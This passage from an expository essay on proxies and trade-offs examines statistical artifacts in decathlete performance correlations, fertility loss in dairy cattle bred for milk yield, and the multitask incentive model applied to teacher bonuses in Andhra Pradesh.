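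Selection can also change the correlation. Suppose a breeder keeps only the animals that reproduce most. Gene variants that improve acquisition, and so also help survival, will spread, but so will variants that shift resources from survival to reproduction. If nearly every animal comes to carry the same good variants for acquisition, σ_A might fall from 2 to 0.5. The correlation would then go from +0.59 to −0.60, provided animals still differed as much in allocation. New harmful mutations would slow this change by making acquisition unequal again, and they will occur more often if acquisition depends on more genes.

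## Decathletes: do trade-offs appear among the best?

A decathlete competes in ten running, jumping and throwing events over two days, and officials convert each result into points and add them up. Decathletes who do well in one event tend to do well in the others, even though some of the events ought to conflict. Sprinting relies on fast muscle fibres that tire quickly, while distance running relies on slower ones that resist fatigue. Heavy shoulders help in the shot put but are extra weight to lift in the high jump.

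Top athletes seem a promising place to look for a frontier. They have trained for years under coaches who try to improve whatever they can, so they probably have less slack than a weaving mill. But selecting only the best athletes can create a negative correlation between events even without a trade-off, and so can several ways of correcting for general ability.

### Trade-offs that appear after a correction

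Van Damme and colleagues studied about 600 world-class decathletes in 2002. According to HealthDay's *The Ten-Sport Trade-Off* (2002), they were surprised to find that good sprinters were also good at endurance. Among only the 100 best, however, the good sprinters were poor endurance runners. The researchers then compared each pair of events across all 600 athletes, controlling for performance in the other eight. They again found a trade-off between the 100 m and the 1500 m, and a similar one between the shot put and the 1500 m.

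Harmon Brown, a coach who chaired the sports science committee of the American athletics federation, gave HealthDay a different explanation. Most decathletes neglect the 1500 m, he said, because it takes a lot of time to train for and no other event demands as much endurance, so the result "reflects choices in training". This would still be a trade-off, since an hour of training can go to only one event, but it need not involve muscle fibres.

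Wilson, Niehaus and colleagues (2014), in *Does individual quality mask the detection of performance trade-offs?*, found a similar pattern in semi-professional soccer players. The players took five athletic tests of power, stamina and speed, and five tests of foot control. In the raw data, several pairs of abilities were positively correlated and none showed a trade-off. Once the researchers corrected for each player's overall quality, those who were faster over 1500 m did worse on power and agility.

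Van Damme and Wilson argue in *Human athletes and the evolution of vertebrate locomotor performance* that trade-offs exist but that differences in general quality can mask them. This is the same idea as unequal acquisition in birds and beetles, and it may well be true. These studies support it only if the corrections would not have produced negative correlations even without trade-offs.

### How a correction can create a trade-off

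Walker and Caddigan collected the personal bests of 611 American college decathletes for *Performance trade-offs and individual quality in decathletes* (2015). All 45 pairs of events were positively correlated, from +0.20 for the shot put and the 1500 m to +0.84 for the shot put and the discus. Walker and Caddigan argue that both earlier studies relied on misleading methods, and list four.

One method, examined below, is to keep only the top performers. Another is to remove the first principal component, the weighted sum of the results that captures the most variation among athletes. When all the events are positively correlated, this sum is roughly an overall score. If there are only two events and an analyst subtracts each athlete's average from both results, an athlete left with +3 in one must have −3 in the other, so the correlation is exactly −1 whatever the athletes' bodies are like.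 The effect is weaker with more events. If n events are all equally correlated, the correlation between any two after the subtraction is −1/(n − 1), which is −0.25 for five events and −0.11 for ten.

The signs of the later components can mislead too, because a mix of positive and negative weights doesn't by itself show a trade-off between events. Each later component has to be at right angles to the first, so if the first has only positive weights, every other component must have some of each sign.

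The remaining method is to compare two events while holding all the others fixed. The 400 m rewards both speed and stamina. If two athletes have the same 400 m time, the better sprinter probably has less stamina, since otherwise he would have run a faster 400 m. This would be true even if speed did not reduce stamina. In the college data, holding only the 400 m fixed changes the correlation between speed in the 100 m and the 1500 m from +0.23 to about −0.38.

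Walker and Caddigan preferred a method that the geneticist Sewell Wright had devised to separate differences in general size from other differences in the shape of animals. It subtracts from each raw correlation the part due to overall ability, after scaling that part to correct for bias. The methods give very different answers for the same athletes:

| Pair of events | Raw correlation | Other eight events held fixed | First component removed | Wright's method |
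|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m and 1500 m | +0.23 | −0.33 | −0.18 | −0.07 |
| 100 m and discus | +0.46 | 0.00 | −0.43 | −0.11 |
| Long jump and shot put | +0.61 | +0.09 | −0.24 | −0.02 |
| 400 m and 1500 m | +0.58 | +0.61 | +0.44 | +0.28 |

To see which method to trust, Walker and Caddigan simulated 2,500 sets of athletes whose true correlations they knew. Holding the other events fixed gave correlations too high by 0.10 on average, with large errors in both directions. Removing the first component gave correlations too low by 0.11 on average. Wright's method had almost no average error.

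With Wright's method, most of the corrected correlations were smaller than 0.1 in either direction. The clearest trade-offs were between the 400 m and the throws, at −0.12 to −0.14. The error range for the correlation between the 100 m and the 1500 m includes zero, and even if the estimate is right, the trade-off is small. Walker and Caddigan calculate that a change in the body that made an athlete 42.7 seconds faster over 1500 m, enough to move him from the middle of the field to the top 2.5 percent, would slow his 100 m by 0.064 seconds. At the 2014 college championship, that would have dropped him 1.5 places in the 100 m on average.

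The scaling in Wright's method, as they applied it, forces the 45 corrected correlations to average zero. The shot put and the discus keep a correlation of +0.26, so other correlations must be negative to balance it. A value of −0.07 may therefore mean only that two events have less in common than most pairs do.

Walker and Caddigan also reanalysed the athletic tests of 28 soccer players from the 2014 study. The corrected correlation between 1500 m speed and a 40 m sprint was +0.11, the opposite of the expected sign. But with so few players, the error was too large for them to be very confident in it.

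### Extrinsic and intrinsic quality

Even with a better statistical method, researchers still have to decide what to correct for. Walker and Caddigan divide general ability into extrinsic quality, which comes from differences in what athletes are exposed to, such as training, diet and infections, and intrinsic quality, which comes from the body itself. Shorter heels, for example, improve both sprinting and endurance, and some people's muscles may respond better to every kind of training.

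They would remove extrinsic quality and leave intrinsic quality alone. Someone who wants to know how the human body links sprinting to endurance should count the heels that help both as well as the muscle fibres that help one at the other's expense. If the heels matter more, the positive correlation correctly describes the body. But a correction based on overall results removes both kinds of quality, because an athlete's scores alone can't show whether he has a good coach or good heels. For this reason, Walker and Caddigan warn against citing even their own small negative correlations as evidence of trade-offs.

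Take an example much like one of theirs. Suppose that one standard deviation more of slow muscle fibre raises 1500 m speed by 0.4 standard deviations and lowers sprint speed by 0.4, while one standard deviation more training raises both by 0.7. If fibre type and training vary independently, the correlation between the two speeds is

0.7 × 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.4 = +0.33.

A change in fibre type alone still makes an athlete better at one event and worse at the other, by the same amount as if everyone trained equally. The same would hold if the +0.49 came from heels rather than training. But more training improves both events. So what happens when a coach pushes for faster sprinting depends on which cause he changes, and we can't tell from the correlation of +0.33 which causes he can change.

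The distinction also helps separate slack from the size of the feasible set. An athlete who trains badly has slack, because better training could improve all his events. An athlete with worse heels has a smaller feasible set, which no coach can change. To find one athlete's frontier, a coach therefore has to hold both kinds of quality fixed, including the intrinsic kind that Walker and Caddigan want to keep. They are asking about the design of the body, while the coach is asking what this athlete would lose by changing his training.

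### Why looking only at the best proves nothing

Suppose people have two abilities, x and y, which are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, so nobody faces a trade-off between them. A selector keeps the top 10 percent by x + y. Among the people selected, the correlation between x and y is about −0.71.

This happens because somebody with a modest x can reach the cut-off only with a high y. The exact figure comes from comparing the sum s = x + y with the difference d = x − y. When x and y have equal variances,

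correlation of x and y = (Var s − Var d) / (Var s + Var d).

Before selection, the sum and difference of the two abilities have equal variance, so the abilities are uncorrelated. Selecting the top 10 percent by sum reduces the variance of the sum to about 17 percent of its original value and leaves the variance of the difference unchanged, which gives a correlation of (0.17 − 1) / (0.17 + 1) ≈ −0.71. If the abilities start with a correlation of +0.5, the variance of the sum is three times that of the difference. Selection reduces it to about half that of the difference, and the correlation among those selected is about −0.33. The top 10 percent show a positive correlation only if the correlation before selection is above +0.71.

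On a graph, the selected people lie just above a line that marks the lowest total the selector accepts. The line slopes downward, as a frontier does, but the most that anyone could achieve may be far beyond it.

Keeping only the top performers can make a positive correlation between two events negative. Walker and Caddigan write that a negative correlation is guaranteed, but a high enough correlation stays positive, and selection affects any two events less when the total covers ten. Van Damme and colleagues studied the 100 best of 600 decathletes. If the ten results are normally distributed with the correlations of the college athletes and count equally, keeping the top sixth by total changes the correlation between the 100 m and the 1500 m from +0.23 to about −0.10. The correlation between an average pair of events would stay slightly positive. Van Damme and colleagues could therefore have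 found that good sprinters in the top 100 tended to be poor distance runners even without a trade-off between the two.

Other studies of top decathletes differ on whether the best are all-rounders. Kenny, Sprevak and colleagues (2005), in *Determinants of success in the Olympic decathlon*, studied 92 decathletes from five Olympic Games and found that success required fairly high performance in every event. They presented this as the opposite of Van Damme's result, but an even spread of performance is compatible with strict trade-offs. On the disc in the first section, for example, the total of x and y is highest where the two are equal.

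Perfect all-rounders could be absent because they are extremely rare, even if no events conflict. Nguyen, Smoliga and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the limits of human athletic performance*, analysed 8,668 decathlons by 1,007 athletes and simulated the careers of athletes with different strengths. An athlete at the 95th percentile in all ten events would almost certainly pass 9,200 points, about 80 more than the highest total in their data. If the ten abilities were independent, only about one person in ten trillion would have that profile. Positive correlations would make such people more common, but they could still be extremely rare.

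In Nguyen and colleagues' raw data, better results in each event went with better results in every other, though the correlation between the 100 m and the 1500 m was only 0.10. After they adjusted for age, the athlete's usual level and the nine earlier events, a faster 100 m went with a slower 1500 m. The 400 m is one of those nine events, so this result may have the same problem as the analysis of the college data that held the other events fixed. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the associations need not be causal, and that specialists who do badly in most events are unlikely to appear in their data.

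### Following the same athletes over time

Repeated results let researchers test whether athletes who usually throw far also usually run slowly, and whether the same athlete runs more slowly than usual when he throws farther than usual. Comparing an athlete with himself removes the effect of lasting differences between athletes, such as talent.

Careau and Wilson (2017), in *Performance trade-offs and ageing in the 'world's greatest athletes'*, separated these two kinds of variation in 6,418 decathlons and heptathlons by 1,369 elite athletes. After accounting for age, experience and wind, they found strong trade-offs among athletes between throwing, jumping and running. They also found a trade-off between throwing and running in how athletes aged.

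Differences among athletes could reflect the selection effect, because only good all-rounders reach elite combined events, so the results on ageing are more interesting. *Performance and Health in Combined Events*, a research review, describes an analysis by Careau and colleagues in which throwing improved with age while running and jumping got worse. That pattern could arise without a trade-off, since technique could improve with practice while speed fades for unrelated reasons. A trade-off becomes more likely if the athletes whose throwing improves most also slow down most, perhaps because they have put on muscle. Careau and Wilson modelled how such changes vary together from athlete to athlete. They conclude that human limits "preclude the simultaneous improvement of performance in multiple dimensions", but that could be true only of athletes who have no slack left.

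The largest of these studies covers triathletes, who swim 3.8 km, cycle 180 km and run 42.2 km in one race. Calsbeek and Careau (2019), in *Survival of the Fastest*, used 149,291 results from 110,134 athletes, ranging from professionals to slow amateurs, and grouped them by finishing time. In the fastest groups, results in the three sports were unrelated or positively correlated. In slower groups, better cyclists and better swimmers tended to be worse runners, but better swimmers did not tend to be worse cyclists. Calsbeek and Careau suggest that the fittest athletes have ample energy for every stage, while less trained athletes who cycle too hard have little left for the run.

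This would mean that trade-offs disappear among the best. But an athlete's finishing time is nearly the sum of the three times being compared, so grouping by finishing time is another selection on a total. In a narrow group, anyone who cycles faster must have lost the time somewhere else. Calsbeek and Careau acknowledge that selecting by overall performance causes statistical problems, and a simple model suggests that these could be serious. The table compares men's cycling and running, using correlations calculated from their covariances, with two normally distributed abilities that have a true correlation of +0.71 and no trade-off:

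| Group by finishing time or total | Among triathletes | Within a triathlete | Model with no trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest tenth | +0.04 | +0.22 | 0.00 |
| Second tenth | −0.69 | −0.30 | −0.83 |
| Fifth tenth | −0.82 | −0.71 | −0.94 |
| Slowest tenth | −0.59 | −0.30 | 0.00 |

In the model, the correlation is strongly negative in the middle groups because each covers only a small range of totals. The best tenth has no upper limit, so its totals vary more and the negative correlation disappears. The model doesn't fit the slowest triathletes, perhaps partly because the data exclude anyone who took more than 17 hours. It also doesn't explain why only running conflicts with the other sports. Tiredness late in the race might explain that. Still, much of the contrast between the fastest athletes and the middle of the field could come from how the athletes were grouped.

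When Calsbeek and Careau pooled slower athletes with the fastest ones, the correlations became positive, even within individual athletes. An athlete who trains more one year than another may get faster in all three sports, so following the same person doesn't remove extrinsic quality.

### Finding an athlete's own frontier

If an athlete improves at both sprinting and distance running without any lasting change in his body, he must have had slack before. If he improves at one and gets worse at the other, he may be on his frontier, or he may have slack and have made a poor change to his training. So following athletes over time can reveal slack more easily than it can show that none remains.

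Comparisons among athletes are less useful for measuring trade-offs, because each athlete has his own feasible set. The correlation between events, whether positive or negative, doesn't show how steep the trade-off is for an athlete who is already at his best.

A coach could learn more by randomly assigning some well-trained decathletes to move some of their weekly hours from sprinting to distance running. If total training stayed the same, the changes in both events would show any trade-off between them. Another group could add distance training without cutting sprinting, which would show whether the athletes had room to do more. Even this might miss harms that take years to appear, such as injuries or a shorter career.

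## Dairy cows: forty years of selection for milk

For decades, dairy breeders chose bulls mainly by how much milk their daughters gave, which was long enough for even slow harms to appear. Milk yield was the proxy, and one omitted good was fertility, or how readily a cow conceives again after calving. Fertility matters to farmers because cows bring in the most money in the months after they calve, and farmers usually have to remove those that fail to conceive from the herd.

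The breeders left fertility out because they thought that milk would rise fastest if they selected for nothing else, and that better management could make up for any genetic loss of fertility (Butler and Moore, 2018, *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions*). Selecting only for milk did raise it fastest, but better management did not make up for the lost fertility.

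### High-yielding herds and high-yielding cows

In a comparison of farms, herds that gave more milk per cow were also more fertile, which could easily have reassured these breeders. *The Association of Level of Milk Production with Reproductive Performance* (Campbell, Hand and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,297 Canadian herds by their pregnancy rate, the percentage of cows available for breeding that become pregnant in each 21-day period, about the length of a cow's reproductive cycle. The rate averaged 12.5 percent. After adjusting for herd size, breed, housing and how many times the cows had calved, it was 0.7 percentage points higher for each extra 1,000 kg of milk that a herd averaged per cow.

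Tempelman's *A fresh look at the reproductive efficiency of high producing cows* describes a study of over 120,000 cows on several hundred American farms. High-yielding herds tended to reproduce better than low-yielding ones, but within a herd, the cows that gave more milk generally reproduced worse. To estimate the two relationships separately, the study used a method from Bello, Steibel and Tempelman's *Hierarchical Bayesian methods to model heterogeneity in cow- and herd-level relationships*. Tempelman attributes the better reproduction of high-yielding herds to management. A farm that milks three times a day, for example, has more chances to notice that a cow is ready to breed.

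Other studies found no such advantage. *Milchleistung und Umweltfaktoren* (2018), a study of 489 German herds, found that cows in high-yielding herds took longer to conceive and needed more inseminations, but these differences disappeared after adjustment for other factors. The high-yielding herds did have healthier udders and replaced fewer cows. *Relationship between Milk Yield and Reproductive Parameters on Three Hungarian Dairy Farms* (Amma, Reiczigel and colleagues, 2024) found that the top quarter of cows by yield took 188 days to conceive after calving, against 146 for the bottom quarter.

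Farmers' decisions can produce some of this difference. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* (Weller, Gershoni and Ezra, 2022) points out that a farmer is more likely to cull a low-yielding cow before she has conceived. A high-yielding cow gets more attempts, so she may enter the records with a very long interval, while a low-yielding cow with the same trouble conceiving never enters them. In *Assessing the Association of the Level of Milk Production with Reproductive Performance*, LeBlanc (2010) considered most traditional fertility measures incomplete or severely biased. He concluded that it was unclear whether yield and pregnancy were associated at all, and warned against using herd data to draw conclusions about individual cows.

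A much larger study suggests that the relationship depends on the herd. Rearte, LeBlanc and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of milk production on reproductive performance in dairy herds*, used 657,968 lactations from 677 herds in Argentina. The table gives the percentage of cows pregnant within 100 days of calving:

| | Cow with her herd's average yield | Cow 400 kg above the average |
|---|---|---|
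| Herds in the lowest quarter for yield | 27.9% | 28.3% |
| Herds in the highest quarter for yield | 31.4% | 30.4% |

The high-yielding herds got more cows pregnant, but their best milkers conceived slightly less often than their average ones. We would expect this if the low-yielding herds had more slack, since a sick or underfed cow gives little milk and conceives poorly. But the differences between cows are tiny, and the herds differ in many other ways.

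*A comprehensive analysis of canonical biological pathways linking milk yield* (Peláez Caro, Arando Arbulu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Spanish dairy goats. Across 32,693 inseminations, fertility was highest at intermediate milk yields and lower at both extremes. The evidence is weak, however, because the researchers gave each goat the pregnancy rate of its group instead of its own result. They grouped goats by the day of insemination, and sometimes also by buck or type of semen. The study therefore can't show whether the heaviest milkers were the ones that failed to conceive. The highest recorded yield, 6,705 kg, also looks like an error, because it is nearly ten times the average.

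High-yielding herds don't necessarily have poor fertility. Among the high-producing herds in *Relationships among total mixed ration nutritional components and reproductive performance*, the pregnancy rate ranged from 10 to 42 percent. A herd near the bottom of that range probably has a lot of room to improve. But breeding can't pass on good feeding or attentive farming, so a breeder can't use these comparisons between herds to predict how selecting for milk will affect fertility.

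### The Minnesota comparison

American Holsteins, the black-and-white cows that dominate the country's dairy industry, gave an average of 6,309 kg of milk a year in 1964 and 11,324 kg in 2004, a rise of 79 percent, while the time they needed to conceive grew by about 30 days. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports these figures. They don't by themselves show that selection was to blame for the slower conception, because farms also changed their feed, housing and working methods over those 40 years.

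The University of Minnesota kept a group of Holsteins that nobody had selected for any trait since 1964. It kept a second group under the same conditions but continuously selected it for high milk yield. Milk yield rose and fertility fell in the selected group, much as they did nationally, while neither changed in the unselected group. Ma and colleagues conclude that the fertility loss was a side effect of selecting for milk, since both groups had the same management and nobody was selecting for low fertility.

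But the same conditions may not have suited both lines equally well. A cow that gives nearly twice as much milk needs more energy, and a diet or routine that is good enough for the unselected cows could give her too little. So the experiment shows that selection lowered fertility under Minnesota's conditions, but the loss might have been smaller or larger under other conditions.

Ireland is an example of a larger loss. Between 1990 and 2001, according to Butler and Moore, the share of Holstein genes in the national herd rose from 8 to 63 percent, mostly through North American bulls. Breeders had developed these cows for energy-dense feed, and on Irish grass they couldn't eat enough to support their milk production. The share of cows that calved after a first insemination fell from 55 to 44 percent.

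Ma and colleagues also compared the DNA of selected and unselected cows and found 234 regions with signs of selection. Of these, 125 contained or lay near a total of 198 genes with a known role in fertility. In those 125 regions, variants that raised milk yield were more likely to lower fertility than in the genome as a whole. Ma and colleagues take this as support for hitchhiking, in which a variant that harms fertility spreads because it sits near one that increases milk. Some of the 198 genes may be in or near these regions by chance, because the regions cover a lot of DNA and many genes affect fertility.

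A loss caused by hitchhiking may be avoidable, because neighbouring variants can separate when chromosomes exchange pieces between generations, and a breeder who looks for the good combination may eventually find it. But when a single variant has opposite effects on two goods, the breeder has to choose between them. The gene *DGAT1* seems to work this way, because selecting its high-fat variant lowers the yield of milk and protein. Breeders wanted all three, and the frequencies of the gene's variants have hardly changed since the mid-1980s.

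### A genetic conflict that is hard to see in the barn

American breeders measure fertility by daughter pregnancy rate, the percentage of a bull's non-pregnant daughters that conceive in each 21-day cycle. Raising the rate from 20% to 25% cuts the average number of cycles a cow needs to conceive from five to four. This saves about 21 days, or roughly four days per point, the same conversion that Ortega (2018) gives for breeding values in *Identification of genes associated with reproductive function in dairy cattle*. The 30 days that American cows lost by 2004 therefore equal about 7.5 points.

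To predict how selection for milk will change this rate, a breeder needs the genetic correlation. This is the correlation between animals' genetic values for two traits, excluding differences due to feed, housing or luck. Ortega cites estimates from −0.35 to −0.60 for milk production and fertility. In Israel, Weller and colleagues estimated −0.38 between protein yield and conception in a cow's first lactation, but only −0.12 by the third.

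Kiser, Clancey and colleagues (2019), in *Identification of loci associated with conception rate in primiparous Holstein cows*, found a genetic correlation of only −0.046 between conception at first insemination and milk yield. With about 1,000 cows, the estimate has a standard error of 0.14, so it is compatible with correlations from about −0.32 to +0.23. They also chose cows from the extremes of fertility and left out those with lameness, disease or difficult births. This sampling helps in finding fertility genes, but if selection for milk harms fertility partly by making cows ill, it misses some of that harm.

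A substantial genetic correlation can be almost invisible when a farmer looks at his cows. Heritability, written h², is the share of the differences among animals that comes from the genes they pass on. The correlation a farmer observes between milk (M) and fertility (F) is

r = r_G · √(h²_M · h²_F) + r_E · √((1 − h²_M)(1 − h²_F)),

where r_G is the genetic correlation and r_E is the correlation between the remaining influences on the two traits. In Israel, heritability was about 0.4 for protein yield and 0.05 for conception. With r_G = −0.38, the genetic term is only −0.05. Weller and colleagues found values of r_E from about zero to just under +0.07. At +0.07, the second term is +0.05 and the observed correlation is almost exactly zero.

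Selection changes only what animals inherit, so the second term does not protect a breeder. If he raises milk by one genetic standard deviation and ignores fertility, he should expect fertility to fall by 0.38 of a genetic standard deviation, even if his best milkers seem to conceive as easily as the rest. The model of acquisition and allocation implies that a conflict can be hidden in the same way in birds and beetles, but in dairy cows it is hidden partly by what the farmer does.

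### When breeders began to count fertility

Norwegian breeders began including fertility in their selection index, the weighted score they use to rank bulls, in 1972. Fertility in their breed, the Norwegian Red, stayed roughly constant between 1985 and 2005 while it declined elsewhere. Israel added fertility to its index in 2000, Ireland in 2001 and the United States in 2003. By 2018, fertility made up 35 percent of the Irish index.

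The decline then stopped in many countries. Butler and Moore report that the average interval between calvings grew by 1.25 days a year in the 1990s, but has levelled off or shortened in many places since the mid-2000s.

Genomic selection sped up the genetic recovery. Breeders used to wait until a bull had enough milking daughters to judge him by, but since 2009 American breeders have been able to estimate a calf's merit from its DNA. DNA estimates help most with fertility because its heritability is low. With records from 100 daughters, a breeder can account for about 92 percent of the variation in bulls' genetic merit if heritability is 0.4, but only about 56 percent if it is 0.05. Ortega reports that genomic information helped raise the yearly genetic gain in milk from 50 to 109 kg over seven years. The yearly change in daughter pregnancy rate went from slightly negative to about +0.3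 points.

A gain of 0.3 points means cows conceive about 1.2 days sooner each year. At that rate, breeding alone would take about 25 years to recover the 30 days.

Management has helped too, though researchers disagree about how much. Consentini, Wiltbank and Sartori (2021) report in *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* that actual pregnancy rates have risen more than genetic merit since 2000. They emphasize timed insemination, in which workers give cows hormones on a schedule so that the cows ovulate at a known time and nobody has to watch for signs of heat. Butler and Moore give most of the credit to breeding, because hormone treatments and feed supplements had only small and inconsistent effects in the studies they cite. Their own research is on grazing herds, which rely less on hormones, so each group may be right about its own kind of farm.

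The Israeli records show that cows' actual conception rate can fall even as their genetic merit for conception rises. Between cows born in 2000 and those born in 2018, genetic merit for conception rose by 2.9 points while merit for protein kept rising. But the actual conception score fell from 55.6 percent for cows born in 1983 to 46.5 percent for cows born in 2018. Over almost the same period, genetic merit for conception rose by 1.8 points, so if the estimates are right, other causes must have lowered conception by about 11 points. Selection for milk may therefore explain little of the Israeli decline, even if it explains the American one well.

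Daughter pregnancy rate, the new measure of fertility, is also a proxy. *Genome-wide association and genomic prediction for a reproductive index* notes that it doesn't account for how many inseminations a cow needed, or whether she had any. *Targeted use of automated estrus detection and strategies to improve fertility outcomes* adds that cows with stronger sexual behaviour can score better, because workers who watch for heat are more likely to inseminate them. Since 2010, American evaluations have also included conception rates, which cover part of what daughter pregnancy rate misses.

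### Was the lost fertility the price of milk?

Milk and fertility have improved together, so breeders may have lost fertility earlier only because they ignored it. An Irish experiment partly supports this. Researchers assembled two groups of cows with similar genetic merit for milk, one with good and one with poor genetic merit for fertility. The groups had similar body weights and gave similar amounts of milk. In the less fertile group, 36 percent of recorded cycles had either ovulation without any sign of heat or heat without ovulation, compared with 2 percent in the other. Poor fertility therefore wasn't necessary at that level of milk production. But the more fertile cows also ate more, so part of the trade-off may have shifted from fertility to the feed bill.

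Breeders also preferred angular cows, which looked like good milkers. But angular cows have low fat reserves, and thin cows tend to be less healthy and less fertile. Butler and Moore think this preference likely contributed directly to the decline in fertility. To the extent that breeders selected for the look itself, they lost fertility without gaining any milk.

Still, the genetic correlation means that breeders did face a trade-off each time they chose bulls. Suppose they know every animal's genetic merit exactly, and that one round of selection for milk alone raises milk by one genetic standard deviation. With a genetic correlation of −0.38, equally strong selection on different indexes gives these results:

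| What breeders select for | Change in milk | Change in fertility |
|---|---|---|
| Milk alone | +1.00 | −0.38 |
| Milk + 0.38 × fertility | +0.92 | 0.00 |
| Milk + 0.6 × fertility | +0.81 | +0.23 |
| Milk + fertility | +0.56 | +0.56 |

All four results are on the Pareto frontier for one round of selection, since no equally strong selection could do better on both traits. The herd itself has slack, because two of the indexes improve both traits. Breeders who ignored fertility lost 0.38 in fertility for the last 8 percent of their gain in milk. In general, holding fertility steady leaves √(1 − r_G²) of the maximum gain in milk, so breeders would lose 20 percent of that gain at Ortega's most pessimistic estimate.

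The real sacrifice would have been larger, because breeders in the 1970s could not judge genetic merit for fertility nearly so well. They would also have had to pay for better records. But they could probably have had most of the milk without most of the fertility loss, and in that sense it is fair to say they neglected fertility.

The recovery is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because breeders got better tools at about the time they changed their goals. If genomic selection doubles the progress in every row of the table, breeders who weight the two traits equally gain 1.11 in each. That is more milk than they used to gain by selecting for milk alone, but they still give up some milk for any gain in fertility. Norway's breeders kept fertility stable long before genomic selection, which is better evidence that the loss was avoidable. A fuller test would also measure how much milk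 they gave up.

Researchers have often explained losses like this by a trade-off in how animals allocate energy, the same one biologists expect in wild birds. Rauw and colleagues did so in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, a 1998 review covering broiler chickens, pigs and dairy cattle. If that were the whole explanation, breeders could restore fertility only by getting cows to eat more, use their food better or give less milk.

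The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than its popularity suggests. *Feed efficiency and resource allocation trade-offs* (Douhard, Rupp and Gilbert, 2022) surveyed experiments that measured how much energy animals use at rest, which roughly indicates how much they use to maintain their bodies. Only a few studies, mainly of growing poultry, found that more productive lines used less energy for maintenance. Animals selected to use feed efficiently tended to use less, but there was little sign of harm to their health or reproduction. However, most of these studies looked at young adults, so they could have missed harm that appears later.

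If milk and fertility were approaching a genetic limit, their genetic correlation should become more negative over time, as selection uses up the variants that improve both. Weller and colleagues looked for this change in Israeli cows born between 1988 and 2016. The genetic correlation between protein yield and conception stayed between −0.37 and −0.38, and neither trait became less heritable. Israeli breeders selected for fertility in only about half of those years, so the limit may be too far away to detect yet.

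## Paying teachers for test scores

Unlike a cow bred for milk yield, a teacher can change how she works when she learns that the proxy, test scores, will affect her pay. She may teach better, or she may spend less time on what the test leaves out, such as curiosity, creative thinking, and skill in speaking and writing.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses the dispute over test-based pay to introduce a theory of incentives for people with several tasks. Supporters expected bonuses to make teachers work harder. Opponents expected teachers to neglect what the tests didn't measure, and preferred a fixed salary. The paper shows that a fixed salary can be best even when good measures exist and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

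### A teacher with two tasks

In their model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each of several tasks. The list of efforts is t. It costs the worker C(t) and brings the employer a benefit B(t), which the employer may be unable to observe. What the employer does observe is a set of signals, x = μ(t) + ε, where μ(t) depends on effort and ε is random error. The wage is αᵀx + β, where α contains a rate of pay for each signal and β is fixed. Together, the two of them gain

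B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα,

where r is the worker's aversion to risk and Σ describes how much the errors vary. The last term is the cost of making someone's pay depend on luck. The employer picks α to make this total as large as possible, knowing that the worker will pick t to maximize αᵀμ(t) − C(t). The employer cares about every task, but the bonus rewards only those that affect a signal.

Suppose a teacher spends t₁ hours a week on maths, which is tested, and t₂ hours on writing, which isn't. She likes teaching enough to value an hour of either at m, and a bonus adds b for each hour of maths. Her effort costs her ½t₁² + ½t₂² + k·t₁t₂. If k is positive, an hour on one subject makes an hour on the other harder, perhaps because she is tired. If k is negative, each makes the other easier, perhaps because a class that has learned to settle down for maths also settles down for writing. As long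 as she has hours to spare, she chooses

t₁ = (m + b − km) / (1 − k²), t₂ = (m − k(m + b)) / (1 − k²).

Each hour that the bonus adds to maths therefore takes k hours from writing, or adds to writing if k is negative. The table assumes that she can work at most 30 hours, and that m is just high enough for her to start with 10 hours of each subject:

| Hours of maths and writing | No bonus | b = 3 | b = 15 |
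|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects compete (k = 0.5) | 10 and 10 | 14 and 8 | 30 and 0 |
| Subjects are independent (k = 0) | 10 and 10 | 13 and 10 | 22.5 and 7.5 |
| Subjects help each other (k = −0.5) | 10 and 10 | 14 and 12 | 20 and 10 |

In the bottom row, a small bonus increases the teaching of both subjects. At b = 5 the teacher has no idle hours left, so each further hour of maths replaces an hour of writing. A bonus of 15 brings writing back to its starting level, and a bonus of 45 would eliminate it.

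In the top row, writing suffers from the start, although the teacher has 10 idle hours. This slack would let her do more of both, but the bonus gives her no reason to use it for writing. Slack makes it possible for both goods to rise, but whether they do depends on how burdensome the worker finds the work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom mainly study the case in which cost depends only on total effort, which here means k = 1. Any bonus, however small, would then move all of this teacher's time to maths. They conclude more generally that the case for rewarding one activity gets weaker as competing activities get harder to measure. They also suggest dividing the work between teachers. If one taught basic skills and another taught higher-level thinking, a bonus for the first would not take time from the second.

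A bonus can improve learning even if it shifts some of teachers' time from good teaching to drilling for the test. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman 2011) uses a version of the model in which teachers can spend time on either activity. An hour of good teaching adds f₁ to what pupils learn, and an hour of drilling adds f₂. Suppose a bonus leads to five more hours of drilling, two taken from good teaching and three from idle time. Pupils still learn more if 5f₂ > 2f₁, that is, if an hour of good teaching adds less than two and a half times as much as an hour of drilling.

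Muralidharan and Sundararaman had two reasons to think that India would meet a condition like this. An earlier national study had found that a quarter of primary teachers were absent on any given day and fewer than half were teaching. Exams are also so central to Indian schooling that good teaching may not differ much from preparing students for a test.

### Andhra Pradesh: bonuses for maths and language

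They tested this in a representative sample of 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, a state in southern India. In 100 randomly chosen schools, each teacher could earn a bonus for the progress of her own pupils in maths and Telugu, the local language. In another 100, all teachers in a school could earn the same bonus for the whole school's progress. The other 100 schools offered no bonus but had the same tests and inspections.

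The bonus was 500 rupees, about $11, for each percentage point that average scores rose beyond the first five. A gain of 11 points in the first year therefore earned 3,000 rupees, or about 3 percent of a year's salary, roughly the average bonus the researchers had planned for. They dropped the five-point threshold in the second year. To discourage teachers from keeping weak pupils away from the final test, they counted anyone who missed it as having made no progress. Outside teams ran the tests and checked who was taking them.

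Pupils also took tests in science and social studies, which earned no bonus. The table shows how far pupils in bonus schools were ahead of those in the other schools, in standard deviations:

| Subject | Bonus? | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Yes | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Telugu | Yes | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Science | No | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Social studies | No | 0.14 | 0.18 |

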